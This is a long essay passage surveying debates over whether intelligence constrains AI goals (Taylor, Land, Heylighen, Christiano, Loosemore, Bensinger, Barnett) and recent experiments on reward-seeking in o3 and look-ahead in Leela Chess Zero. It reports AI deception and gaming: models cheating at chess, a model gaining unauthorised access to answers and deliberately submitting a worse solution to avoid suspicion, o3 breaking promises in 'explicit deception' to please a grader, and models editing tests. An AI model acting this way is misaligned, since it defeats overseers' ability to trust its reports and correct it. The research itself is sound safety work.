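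According to Arbital, the thesis was meant to answer claims of inevitability, such as that any AI told to make paperclips would reflect on the goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. Yudkowsky wanted to establish that people can build a kind AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI will not become kind by itself. Neither conclusion requires all goals to be equally likely. But in his strong form of the thesis, an agent needs no extra complexity or blind spot to pursue a strange goal, which implies that intelligence itself does not favour some goals over others. Most critics who think goals and intelligence develop together dispute that claim.

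### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor places her view between the strong form of orthogonality and what she calls diagonality, the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving all agents the same ones. The name refers to an oblique line, which is neither parallel nor at right angles to another. Her rough guess is that values are 3 degrees away from the diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what this number would measure.

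Taylor objects to picturing the mind as two separate parts, beliefs that improve with learning and values that stay the same. A chess engine fits this picture well, but she argues that minds in general do not.

One of her arguments is about consistency. An agent that compares 1,000 outcomes has 499,500 pairs to rank, and the real world offers far more outcomes. A simple agent cannot check all its preferences against each other, so some will conflict. A more intelligent agent will find and remove more of these conflicts, partly because other agents could exploit them. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it has to give up one of these preferences, and its choice determines whether it ends up liking A, B, or C best. Becoming more intelligent has then changed the agent's values without determining what they changed to.

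Taylor's model for this kind of change is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities are prices in a betting market where the traders are computer programs, and a bet pays 1 if the statement is true. Suppose the price of statement A is 0.70 and the price of "A or B" is 0.50. Since "A or B" is true whenever A is, a trader can sell a bet on A, buy a bet on "A or B", and be sure of gaining at least 0.20. Trades like this move the prices until the easy profit is gone. If nobody can ever prove or refute either statement, the market might settle at 0.50 and 0.60, or at 0.70 and 0.80. So more thinking makes the prices consistent but doesn't lead to a unique answer.

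An agent that reasoned about what outcomes are worth might revise its values in the same way. But a designer can also build an agent whose reasoning does not change its final standard. AlphaZero revised its estimates of how good positions were throughout its training, but its designers had fixed the value of a win at +1. A paperclip maximiser built this way would also have no circular preferences to remove. Taylor's argument is more convincing for minds that begin with disordered, half-formed wants, as people do.

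### Telling values from beliefs

Taylor also argues that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values. In an invented example, Ann and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day causes either of them 1 point of annoyance.

| | Chance of rain | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost without umbrella | Expected cost with umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
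| Ann | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose Ann thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet, while Ben expects rain but doesn't mind getting wet much. Both take an umbrella. The expected unpleasantness of each option is exactly 1.6 times as great for Ann as for Ben, so nobody could tell from this choice who dislikes getting wet more and who thinks rain is more likely. Nobody claims that beliefs are independent of intelligence. Taylor argues that if beliefs and values can be exchanged like this, we should also doubt that values are independent of intelligence.

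She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. It is weakest against a machine whose parts people can inspect. Stockfish's code, for example, handles the result of the game in one place and the search in another. A large neural network trained as a whole may not separate the two.

The exchange also affects Yudkowsky's argument from payment, in which aliens offer a fortune for every paperclip. Taylor points out that Yudkowsky has replaced a strange value with a strange belief. People who held that belief would keep revising it as they learned more, asking whether the aliens were honest, which aliens were most able to pay, and what they would accept as a paperclip. Someone who wanted paperclips for their own sake would only have to ask what counts as a paperclip, so being paid to make paperclips is less like having a fixed final goal than it first appears.

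### Goals whose concepts break down

People usually express a goal in terms of things they think exist. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents form more accurate ideas of what exists, and that this can change their goals. The sceptic on Arbital suggested an extreme case, a machine whose goal is to maximise phlogiston.

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Charcoal left so little ash that they thought it was almost pure phlogiston. A candle in a closed jar went out, they thought, because the air could not absorb any more. Imagine that someone in 1750 builds a machine to fill the world with phlogiston. At first it stockpiles charcoal. Then its chemistry improves, and it discovers that burning things combine with oxygen and that there is no phlogiston. It could interpret its goal in several ways:

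| What "phlogiston" might now mean | What the machine would do |
|---|---|
| The substance that chemists believed in | Nothing, since no plan can produce any |
| Whatever makes things able to burn | Stockpile charcoal, oil and hydrogen |
| Whatever puts out a candle in a closed jar | Remove the oxygen from the air |

Each interpretation matches part of what chemists said about phlogiston in 1750, but acting on the last would suffocate everyone. The machine can't use its old goal to choose among them, because that goal was about phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Learning more chemistry won't help either, since the machine already has all the relevant facts. What it does next depends on how its designers built it, whether or not they planned for such a surprise.

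This cannot happen with checkmate. The rules of chess say that a king is checkmated when it is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. An engine may learn that a position it had evaluated as lost is winning, but it will never find a position in which it is unclear whether the king is checkmated. Learning that chess pieces are made of atoms would not help or hinder the engine, because the definition is only about positions.

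An engine's steadiness is therefore poor evidence about goals that concern the outside world. Even a robot that wanted to win as many real chess games as possible would have to interpret its goal, such as by deciding whether to count games against a copy of itself or against an opponent it had built to lose.

One possible solution is for the agent to work out which states in its new picture of the world correspond to which states in the old one, and then apply its old scoring. Taylor finds the known methods for doing this, including one from MIRI, unsatisfactory. She suspects that paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and would seem a less natural category to much more intelligent ones.

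People often find it easy to translate their goals into a new theory of the world. Students who learn that a table is mostly empty space still want somewhere to put their books. Paperclips seem more like tables, which physics explained, than like phlogiston, which chemistry showed did not exist, because any future physics will have to account for bent pieces of wire. A maximiser would have to decide some borderline cases arbitrarily, but it could go on making paperclips of some kind. Goals such as justice or human happiness are more vulnerable, since people already disagree about what they mean. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a machine human values. Taylor thinks that language and reflection help to form those values, so there may be no finished set inside us to copy.

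### Land and the drive for more intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further than Taylor. He thinks that as intelligence grows, goals converge on intelligence itself. He starts from the drives that Omohundro expected in almost any advanced AI, such as protecting itself, using resources efficiently and acquiring more of them. Most writers treat these drives as means to some other goal. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's claim that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that nature has only ever produced ends by exaggerating means. For example, a taste for sweet things helped our ancestors find energy-rich fruit, and people now eat cake because they like it.

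But the taste for cake also counts against Land. This taste began as a means of survival and became an end that can now shorten a person's life. If nature turns means into ends, it can produce ends that are no longer useful for anything else. Pollack finds Land's account of the origin of our values plausible, but replies that if there is nothing beyond nature, he is free to choose any goal he likes, including the health and happiness of human societies.

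Land also changed the story of Gandhi and the pill so that the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may alter his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi must then choose between trusting intelligence and trusting something else, and that anyone who reasons about the choice is already trusting intelligence.

Gandhi can still judge the pill by his present values, even if he can't foresee exactly what it will do. Suppose it would make him three times as effective, with a 50% chance of leaving him indifferent to human life. If the good he does now counts as 1, taking the pill is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and he should take it. If the 50% risk is instead that he will want to kill people, and will be just as effective at killing, the pill is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, and he should refuse. He could also ask for a smaller dose, or study the pill for another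 ten years.

### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) restates Land's position in a form that is easier to test. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality. The author argues against what the essay calls empirical orthogonality, the expectation that arbitrary goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. The author thinks agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open have an advantage over those that do not.

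On this view, a goal like maximising paperclips is a disadvantage because it takes work to keep. The maximiser has to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It has to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that it does so because of an accident in its training. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips, while its rivals accept such changes.

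How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose two machines start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year, while the other loses 1% of its doubled total to keeping its goal intact, so it grows by a factor of 1.98. After 100 years, the first machine has 2.7 times the resources of the second. Growth at this rate could not last much longer, because 100 doublings would turn a kilogram into more than half the mass of the Sun, and fewer than 180 would use up all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Even then, the first machine would have only about six times as much as the second. With a 5% handicap, however, it would have about 170 times as much after 100 years. Nobody knows how large the real handicap would be, or whether there would be one.

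Yudkowsky's reply to the objection about curiosity applies here too. A paperclip maximiser could do science and gather resources, and make no paperclips until the competition was over. The essay's author grants that an agent can act curiously without having curiosity as a final goal, but says this does not show that the goal behind the curiosity would survive. That is correct, but the argument from selection still needs evidence that staying devoted to a simple goal puts an agent at a disadvantage.

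The essay's evidence comes from people. Evolution gave us drives for status and exploration, and with enough intelligence these drives led to rockets, abstract mathematics and people ruining their lives over chess. The author concludes that intelligence transforms the goals it serves. Human goals have broadened, but they have not converged on a love of intelligence. Many very intelligent people care most about their children, and the author admits that people still enjoy dinner and flirting.

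Selection might not favour intelligence either. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful without it. The commenter added that vast numbers of simple programs that replicated quickly and copied useful tricks from each other might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

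The author accepts that lock-in is a strong objection. A machine with a simple goal might gain control of the world before selection had time to act, and then prevent rivals from appearing. The author answers that staying in control would also be hard, because the machine would have to repair itself, watch for threats and police its own descendants. This would take a great deal of intelligence, but the machine could still value that intelligence only as a means to its simple goal.

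The essay also lists findings that would count against this view. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their picture of the world changes dramatically. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents devoted to becoming more intelligent regularly lose to agents with narrow goals.

### Values as a guide to what matters

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, bases his objection on how living things came to have values. He explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that when an animal spits out a bitter berry, taste is substituting for natural selection, which might otherwise have eliminated the animal for eating poison. These values also direct attention, so an animal notices food, danger and places to hide more than other things in view. Knowledge and values evolved together because each was useless without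 the other.

Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs this kind of filter. A chess player who examined every sequence of moves in a 60-turn game, with about 30 legal moves at each turn, would have to consider 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. The real world is far more complicated. He concludes that a machine that judged everything by a single measure, such as the number of paperclips, would face more possibilities than it could consider. To remove every obstacle to its plan, it would have to think about rust, termites, nesting birds and meteorites, and about how its precautions against each affected the others.

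Chess programs face the same explosion of possibilities, and they play superbly. AlphaZero learned which moves were worth examining by playing against itself, and its only measure of success was the result of each game. A system with one fixed objective can therefore learn what is relevant to that objective, at least in chess. The outside world is much harder, but a machine acting in it would not need a complete list of obstacles any more than a factory manager does. It could deal with the likely ones and respond to the others as they came up.

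Reasoning can also substitute for an evolved drive, though sometimes badly. People born without the ability to feel pain learn to check their feet for cuts and test bathwater before getting in because they know that injuries are harmful. They still get hurt far more often than other people, so built-in drives have advantages for a creature that thinks as slowly as we do. A machine that could check itself a thousand times a second might lose much less by not having them.

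Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human knowledge and human values from the same texts. He thinks a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. He adds that the texts are unlikely to contain plans for murder or for overthrowing a government. But thrillers and history books contain many such plans, so a model that learns to continue human writing learns to continue those too. His argument is a reason to expect decent behaviour by default, but it does not show that a model with other goals is impossible.

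Land's followers and Heylighen both appeal to selection, but reach opposite conclusions about the danger. Heylighen says that people select AI systems for being useful, so the systems have no reason to seek power or survival. According to the 2026 essay, competition will reward seeking both. Who is right may depend on who does the selecting. A company that replaces any model its customers dislike selects for models that please them, while programs that copied themselves from computer to computer without permission would be under selection for survival.

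### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's case but thought him far too confident. In the comments under Arbital's article, he was surprised that people, including Yudkowsky, gave the thesis a 99% chance of being true. The two turned out to be using different standards. For Yudkowsky, the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could think, say, 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have practically the same technology. Christiano had assumed the thesis required the gap to shrink towards zero as agents became more sophisticated. An agent that always lost 5% of its efficiency to an awkward goal would therefore fit the thesis as Yudkowsky understood it, but not as Christiano did.

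Christiano thought 99% confidence in the thesis was too high even if 50% efficiency was enough, though he would then have called the thesis very likely. The only robust argument he saw for it was about agents with unlimited computing power, like AIXI, and efficiency can't be judged from such agents. Besides his worries about unruly internal processes and complex goals, he suggested that some useful algorithms might work naturally only for goals about a machine's own sensory inputs. Redirecting them towards the outside world might then use a constant share of the machine's resources. He put more weight on the general point that nobody understood large minds well enough to be so sure.

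Christiano's estimate that a 5% handicap would barely matter applied to a single race between two projects. He added that it would matter more over a longer period if good and bad luck averaged out. He worried more that people would misjudge the size of a handicap. He warned that it is easy to argue carelessly that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%.

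These doubts did not make Christiano more hopeful about AI. He thought most plausible ways for orthogonality to fail would be bad news, because human values were more likely to be a handicap than the goal of making paperclips. If machines converged on acquiring resources or becoming more intelligent, people would be no safer than with a paperclip maximiser, since both kinds of machine could use the atoms we are made of. The 2026 essay openly acknowledges that it does not promise love for humans, although its author hopes that such a future might still contain understanding and beauty.

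Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, commented on Taylor's post that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours. In Taylor's view, developers can still influence a machine's values, as a sailor can steer in a strong current. If Land is right, they can't, and people who want human values to shape the future would have to avoid building a superintelligence.

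## Whether a machine that understands its instructions will follow what was meant

Developers who can influence a machine's values still have to communicate which values they want. A chess engine is never told what its designers want, but a general AI would take instructions in ordinary language, and people leave most of what they mean unstated.

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined programmers telling an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and the computer putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Nobody who asked for more pleasure would mean that. But a machine able to do this to everyone would have to understand people very well, so it would know that the programmers didn't mean it, and it is unclear why it would go ahead anyway.

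*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023) reports an objection that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised in a public debate on AI risk. She called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects and still not understand why they had made a request. Her example was an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they are the source of carbon emissions.

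### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had earlier published an article about the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", and he gave the argument in full in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015). He thinks that people who tell stories like the one about the dopamine drip are imagining a machine that never doubts its own conclusions. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and argues that no superintelligence could live with it:

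1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short, so its conclusion may depend on where it stopped.
2. It would also know that fallible people wrote its goal code, and that those people are now calling the drip an obvious mistake.
3. If it goes ahead, it acts as though its conclusion cannot be wrong while knowing that it can.
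4. A reasoning system with such a contradiction at its core becomes irrational in everything it does, so it would never grow intelligent enough to be unstoppable.

Loosemore insists that he is asking the machine only to be consistent, and that human morality has nothing to do with it. He also questions how such a machine could have got so far. If it ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip, it has presumably ignored such evidence many times before and would have learned very little about the world. If somebody did build one, he expects it would notice the contradiction and recommend its own redesign long before anyone gave it access to dopamine.

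The first step is true even of chess engines, since a deeper search might have found a better move. That is a reason to doubt the move but not the aim of winning. Loosemore treats these two kinds of doubt as the same. A machine that detects a possible error in its reasoning should check that reasoning, whatever its goal. But if it learns that its makers wish they had given it a different goal, it has a reason to change course only if its choices depend on their wishes.

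### The genie that doesn't care

Bensinger made this reply in his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care," which answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. In the essay, a man wishes for his values to be fulfilled and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. He reasons that the genie, a superintelligence, can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help him, and that nobody had made it hate him. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood the wish perfectly and was indifferent to what he meant by it.

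A commenter under Loosemore's essay made the same point in programming terms. If programmers write one definition of benevolence, B001, when they would prefer another, B002, a superintelligence will see the difference. The commenter asked why a machine that maximises B001 would then switch to B002. Loosemore replied that the commenter was only repeating the view his essay had shown to be incoherent.

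People are in a similar position with natural selection. MIRI's technical agenda observed that when people learn that sex is pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, they do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent. They understand the process that made them and still want what they wanted before. The comparison is imperfect, because natural selection has no wishes and cannot object. But people who use contraception are not being inconsistent, and would not be even if natural selection could object.

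Loosemore and Bensinger agree that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, and that a machine would abandon the drip if its choices depended on what its makers meant. They disagree about whether intelligence is enough to make its choices depend on that.

Suppose the drip would produce 100 units of pleasure as the code measures it, while better medicine and more free time would produce 60. The machine is 99% sure that its makers never meant it to use the drip. If it scores plans by pleasure alone, the drip still wins by 100 to 60, and the machine can use its knowledge of what they meant only to predict who will resist. Now suppose a second machine has the same beliefs and plans equally well, but is trying to do what its makers meant, and counts the drip as −100 if they did not mean it. The drip is then worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, so this machine chooses medicine and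 free time.

### Asking the programmers first

Loosemore thinks the dependence is easy to build. Programmers could add what he calls checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers now say they intended, and step in at any hint of a mismatch. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and called it an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this absurd, because a machine that is supposed to check before it acts should have checked with the programmers before rewiring them.

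Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different designs. The machine in Yudkowsky's example is built to increase its programmers' approval, and one way to do that is to change the programmers. In Loosemore's design, the machine can take an action only if the programmers approve of it, and this condition also applies to changing the programmers.

| Role of the makers' approval | What the machine does when it learns that they object to the drip |
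|---|---|
| None | Prepares for their resistance and goes ahead |
| Adds to the score of a plan | Looks for the cheapest way to get their approval, which may be to deceive or alter them |
| Every action requires it | Asks, and drops the plan |

The last design is the best of the three, but its programmers still have a lot to specify, including what counts as an action and what counts as asking. A machine that wanted to install the drips could describe them as "a voluntary wellness programme" and get approval. In the discussion of Bensinger's essay, Loosemore said that the check would be part of the goal itself, so the machine would want to carry it out properly rather than evade it. Another participant answered that this assumes the programmers have already done the hard part, which is giving the machine the goal they had in mind.

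Bensinger thinks programmers would solve the problem if they found a reliable way to make a machine care about their true intentions, but he denies that the machine will solve it for them. People write the first version of the program, which he calls the seed, before it is clever enough to understand an instruction like "become friendly once you know what that means", so they have to give it criteria it can already apply. If those criteria are slightly wrong, the superintelligence that grows from the seed will understand the mistake better than its programmers do but have no motive to correct it.

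Bensinger is right about the disputed step. Loosemore gives good reasons for engineers to make a machine's choices depend on their intentions, but a machine without that dependence is not self-contradictory. Loosemore's question about the machine's development is harder to answer. Developers test their systems, and would probably repair or scrap one that kept going against their obvious wishes in small matters. So a machine as crudely literal as the one with the drips is unlikely to become very powerful before its developers notice the problem. But a machine whose choices depended on something that usually coincides with its developers' wishes could pass the same tests.

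### The burning building

Bensinger's argument about the seed assumes that a machine will have a goal before it understands people. Language models reverse this order, since they learn from human writing before developers train them to be useful. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's AIs have to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, though an AI could still understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

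This order surprised people at MIRI. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone who thought controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI would become so good with language so early.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that they should also have become more optimistic. Barnett separated three tasks that people tend to run together:

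- getting an AI to understand what people value
- specifying those values in a form that people can use, such as a function that gives the value of any outcome
- getting an AI to care about maximising that function

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble understanding human values. But he thought MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify those values and to get an AI to care about them. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's best language model at the time, had made specifying them look much easier.

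His evidence includes a story from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever outcome you specify more likely by resetting time whenever something else happens. It does not understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could add that you want her alive, healthy and not traumatised, and that you would rather the dog survived too, but you cannot list everything you care about in advance. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality.

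Barnett's other main example is a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about.

Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at a task like filling a cauldron. GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4's answers distinguished good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person's. Barnett thought people would soon be able to use such a model's answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about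 maximising human value.

### What MIRI says it meant

Yudkowsky rejects this reading of the story. In a note he added to it in 2024, he says it was about how much information human values contain, and never about what a superintelligence could understand or predict. The amount matters because all of that information has to get into the machine's preferences. In the discussion of Barnett's post, he distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences. Training rewards accurate predictions directly, so he had always expected an advanced AI to predict people well. On his account, complicated values make it harder to give a machine the right preferences because there is more to get wrong.

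Barnett answered that the values no longer have to be complicated from the programmer's point of view. If a model can already judge outcomes, a short line of code can refer to its judgements, and the machine then has to care only about "whatever this model calls good". One participant replied that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and that nobody would say this solved part of the alignment problem.

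As the telephone comparison shows, having a source of good advice does not make anyone want to follow it. But language models are more useful than the comparison suggests, because developers can collect millions of judgements from one model and use them to train another, as some already do. Programmers no longer have to list the values themselves. That leaves the question Bensinger's essay raised, whether the trained model will care about those values or about something else that earned the same scores in training.

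A year later, Barnett restated his point without relying on MIRI's past statements. Around 2015, he wrote, people who worried about AI commonly expected developers to give a machine a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. He concluded that the worry about rigid literalism was misguided, at least for current models.

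The evidence favours Barnett on that narrower claim, though Loosemore deserves some credit too. He had contrasted machines that reason from explicit goal statements with systems that weigh very large numbers of weak constraints at once, as he thought human minds do, and he expected the second kind to take context into account. Language models are much more like the second kind.

However, the chatbots' good behaviour does not show what causes it. Another participant in the 2023 discussion asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them. That is a fair question, but the optimists would also need evidence that it did share them. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program grades their answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows those intentions will behave the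 same way as one that tries to please the grader.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some language models cheated when told to beat a chess engine. Critics objected that the prompt had invited cheating. If so, the models may not have gone against anyone's intentions.

Concealment is a better sign that a model knows what people want and is doing something else. According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, the model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. A model that had misunderstood the task would have had no reason to hide anything. But one incident cannot show how often a model's choices depend on its grader.

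### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed an experiment to measure how much a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. They changed what the model believed about its grader and observed whether the model's behaviour changed too (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*).

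The simplest method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. One version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. It answered 4. But capable models often treat such information as suspect. Some treated it as a trap, and one followed the user's request because it predicted that graders would reward that.

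The researchers therefore gave the model these beliefs through training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, that described an invented world as if it were real, and then trained the model under study on them. The documents described the preferences of various people and programs but included no examples of an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no such behaviour to copy.

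At first they used harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Teaching a model that the grader likes single quotes is not enough, because a model that starts to use them may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted single quotes and users wanted double, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure, which they call the grader gap, is

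gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A model's gap is 0 if it ignores both parties, 100 percentage points if it always obeys the grader, and −100 points if it always obeys users. For averages over many tasks, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, so that a rise from 50% to 75% counts the same as one from 90% to about 96%, because both triple the odds.

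The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The documents covered four subjects, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European Union law included as a comparison that should matter little to a programmer. These four subjects make six pairs. The researchers used three points of style and two opposite worlds for each pair, so they trained 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 copies of each version of o3.

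Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever rival the grader faced. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The growth was clear on short programming problems, but smaller and less certain on longer exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

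### Keeping a promise

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty, because quotation marks have no moral importance. Some copies of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

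| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made almost no difference when the grader wanted the task finished. It almost stopped lying when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The gap between the two cases was small for the early version and large for the late version.

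One transcript closely resembles Bensinger's genie. The late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task got done. It reasoned that the code would fail the grader's tests if it kept its word. It described its own plan as "explicit deception", made the promise and then used the tool. The researchers say they picked their transcripts for effect, so this one shows only that such reasoning occurs. But in it, a system represented its developers' wishes correctly, noticed the conflict and acted against those wishes, without the general breakdown that Loosemore predicted.

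It also supports Barnett's view that literalism was the wrong thing to expect. The model understood that two parties wanted different things and did what the one giving out the scores wanted, rather than taking an instruction too literally.

### How far the result can be trusted

The researchers checked their method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the copy trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader. Something in the documents may also have made the grader more persuasive than the other parties. That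 could inflate every gap, but it would not easily explain why the gap grew during o3's training, because every version read the same documents.

A further check used models from another organisation, Redwood Research, whose training had led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that the models had picked up a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

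The o3 results come from a single training run, and mostly from short, simple tasks. Because that run left out safety training, the results do not show how the public version of o3 would have behaved. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody looked for. The comparison covers only the parties the researchers thought of. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for instance, might have outweighed the grader if the documents had included them.

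The experiment also leaves open why a model sides with its grader. The model might pursue high scores only as a means, perhaps to keep its developers from modifying it, much as a person might play chess for money. Or it might pursue them for their own sake, which would be goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that training was not meant to instil. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The two kinds of model would behave alike under a grader's supervision, but one that pursued scores only for protection would have no reason to keep satisfying a grader that could no longer affect it.

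## What trained systems turn out to pursue

People can't find a language model's objective by reading the model, as they can by reading Stockfish's code. The developers know which answers they rewarded, but the model itself is a huge collection of unlabelled numbers that training adjusted. To learn whose wishes o3 followed, researchers had to change its beliefs and watch what it did.

Trained chess and Go programs are easier to study because the rules define what counts as a win. Researchers can compare every move with the training objective.

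### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

Leela Chess Zero is a free engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its network plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess even without a search. The network takes in a position, passes it once through 15 layers of calculation and gives a probability for each legal move. It might do this with thousands of rules of thumb about what good moves look like, or training might have taught it to work out what will happen next.

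In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's network considers future moves. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because rules of thumb were less likely to solve those. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4.

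Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could tamper with one square at a time:

1. They ran the network on a puzzle and noted the probability it gave to the winning move.
2. They altered a small detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the altered position.
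3. They ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. They measured how much less likely the winning move became.

Tampering with the square of the player's second move in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Tampering with whichever unrelated square mattered most in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which takes a move from 50% to about 37%. A network that judged only the current position would have no special use for a square like h4, where nothing happens until White's second move.

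Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program to read the square of the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a program trained the same way on a network with random settings. One number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, controlled how much information passed from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. Setting that number alone to zero seriously damaged the choice of move in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

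Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. How much the network looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

This is good evidence against the idea that a trained network can only match patterns. Nobody programmed a search into Leela's network, but training it to imitate the results of an outside search produced a network that works partly like a search. Look-ahead can serve any objective, though, so finding it does not show which objective the network pursues.

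### A checkmate found and then dropped

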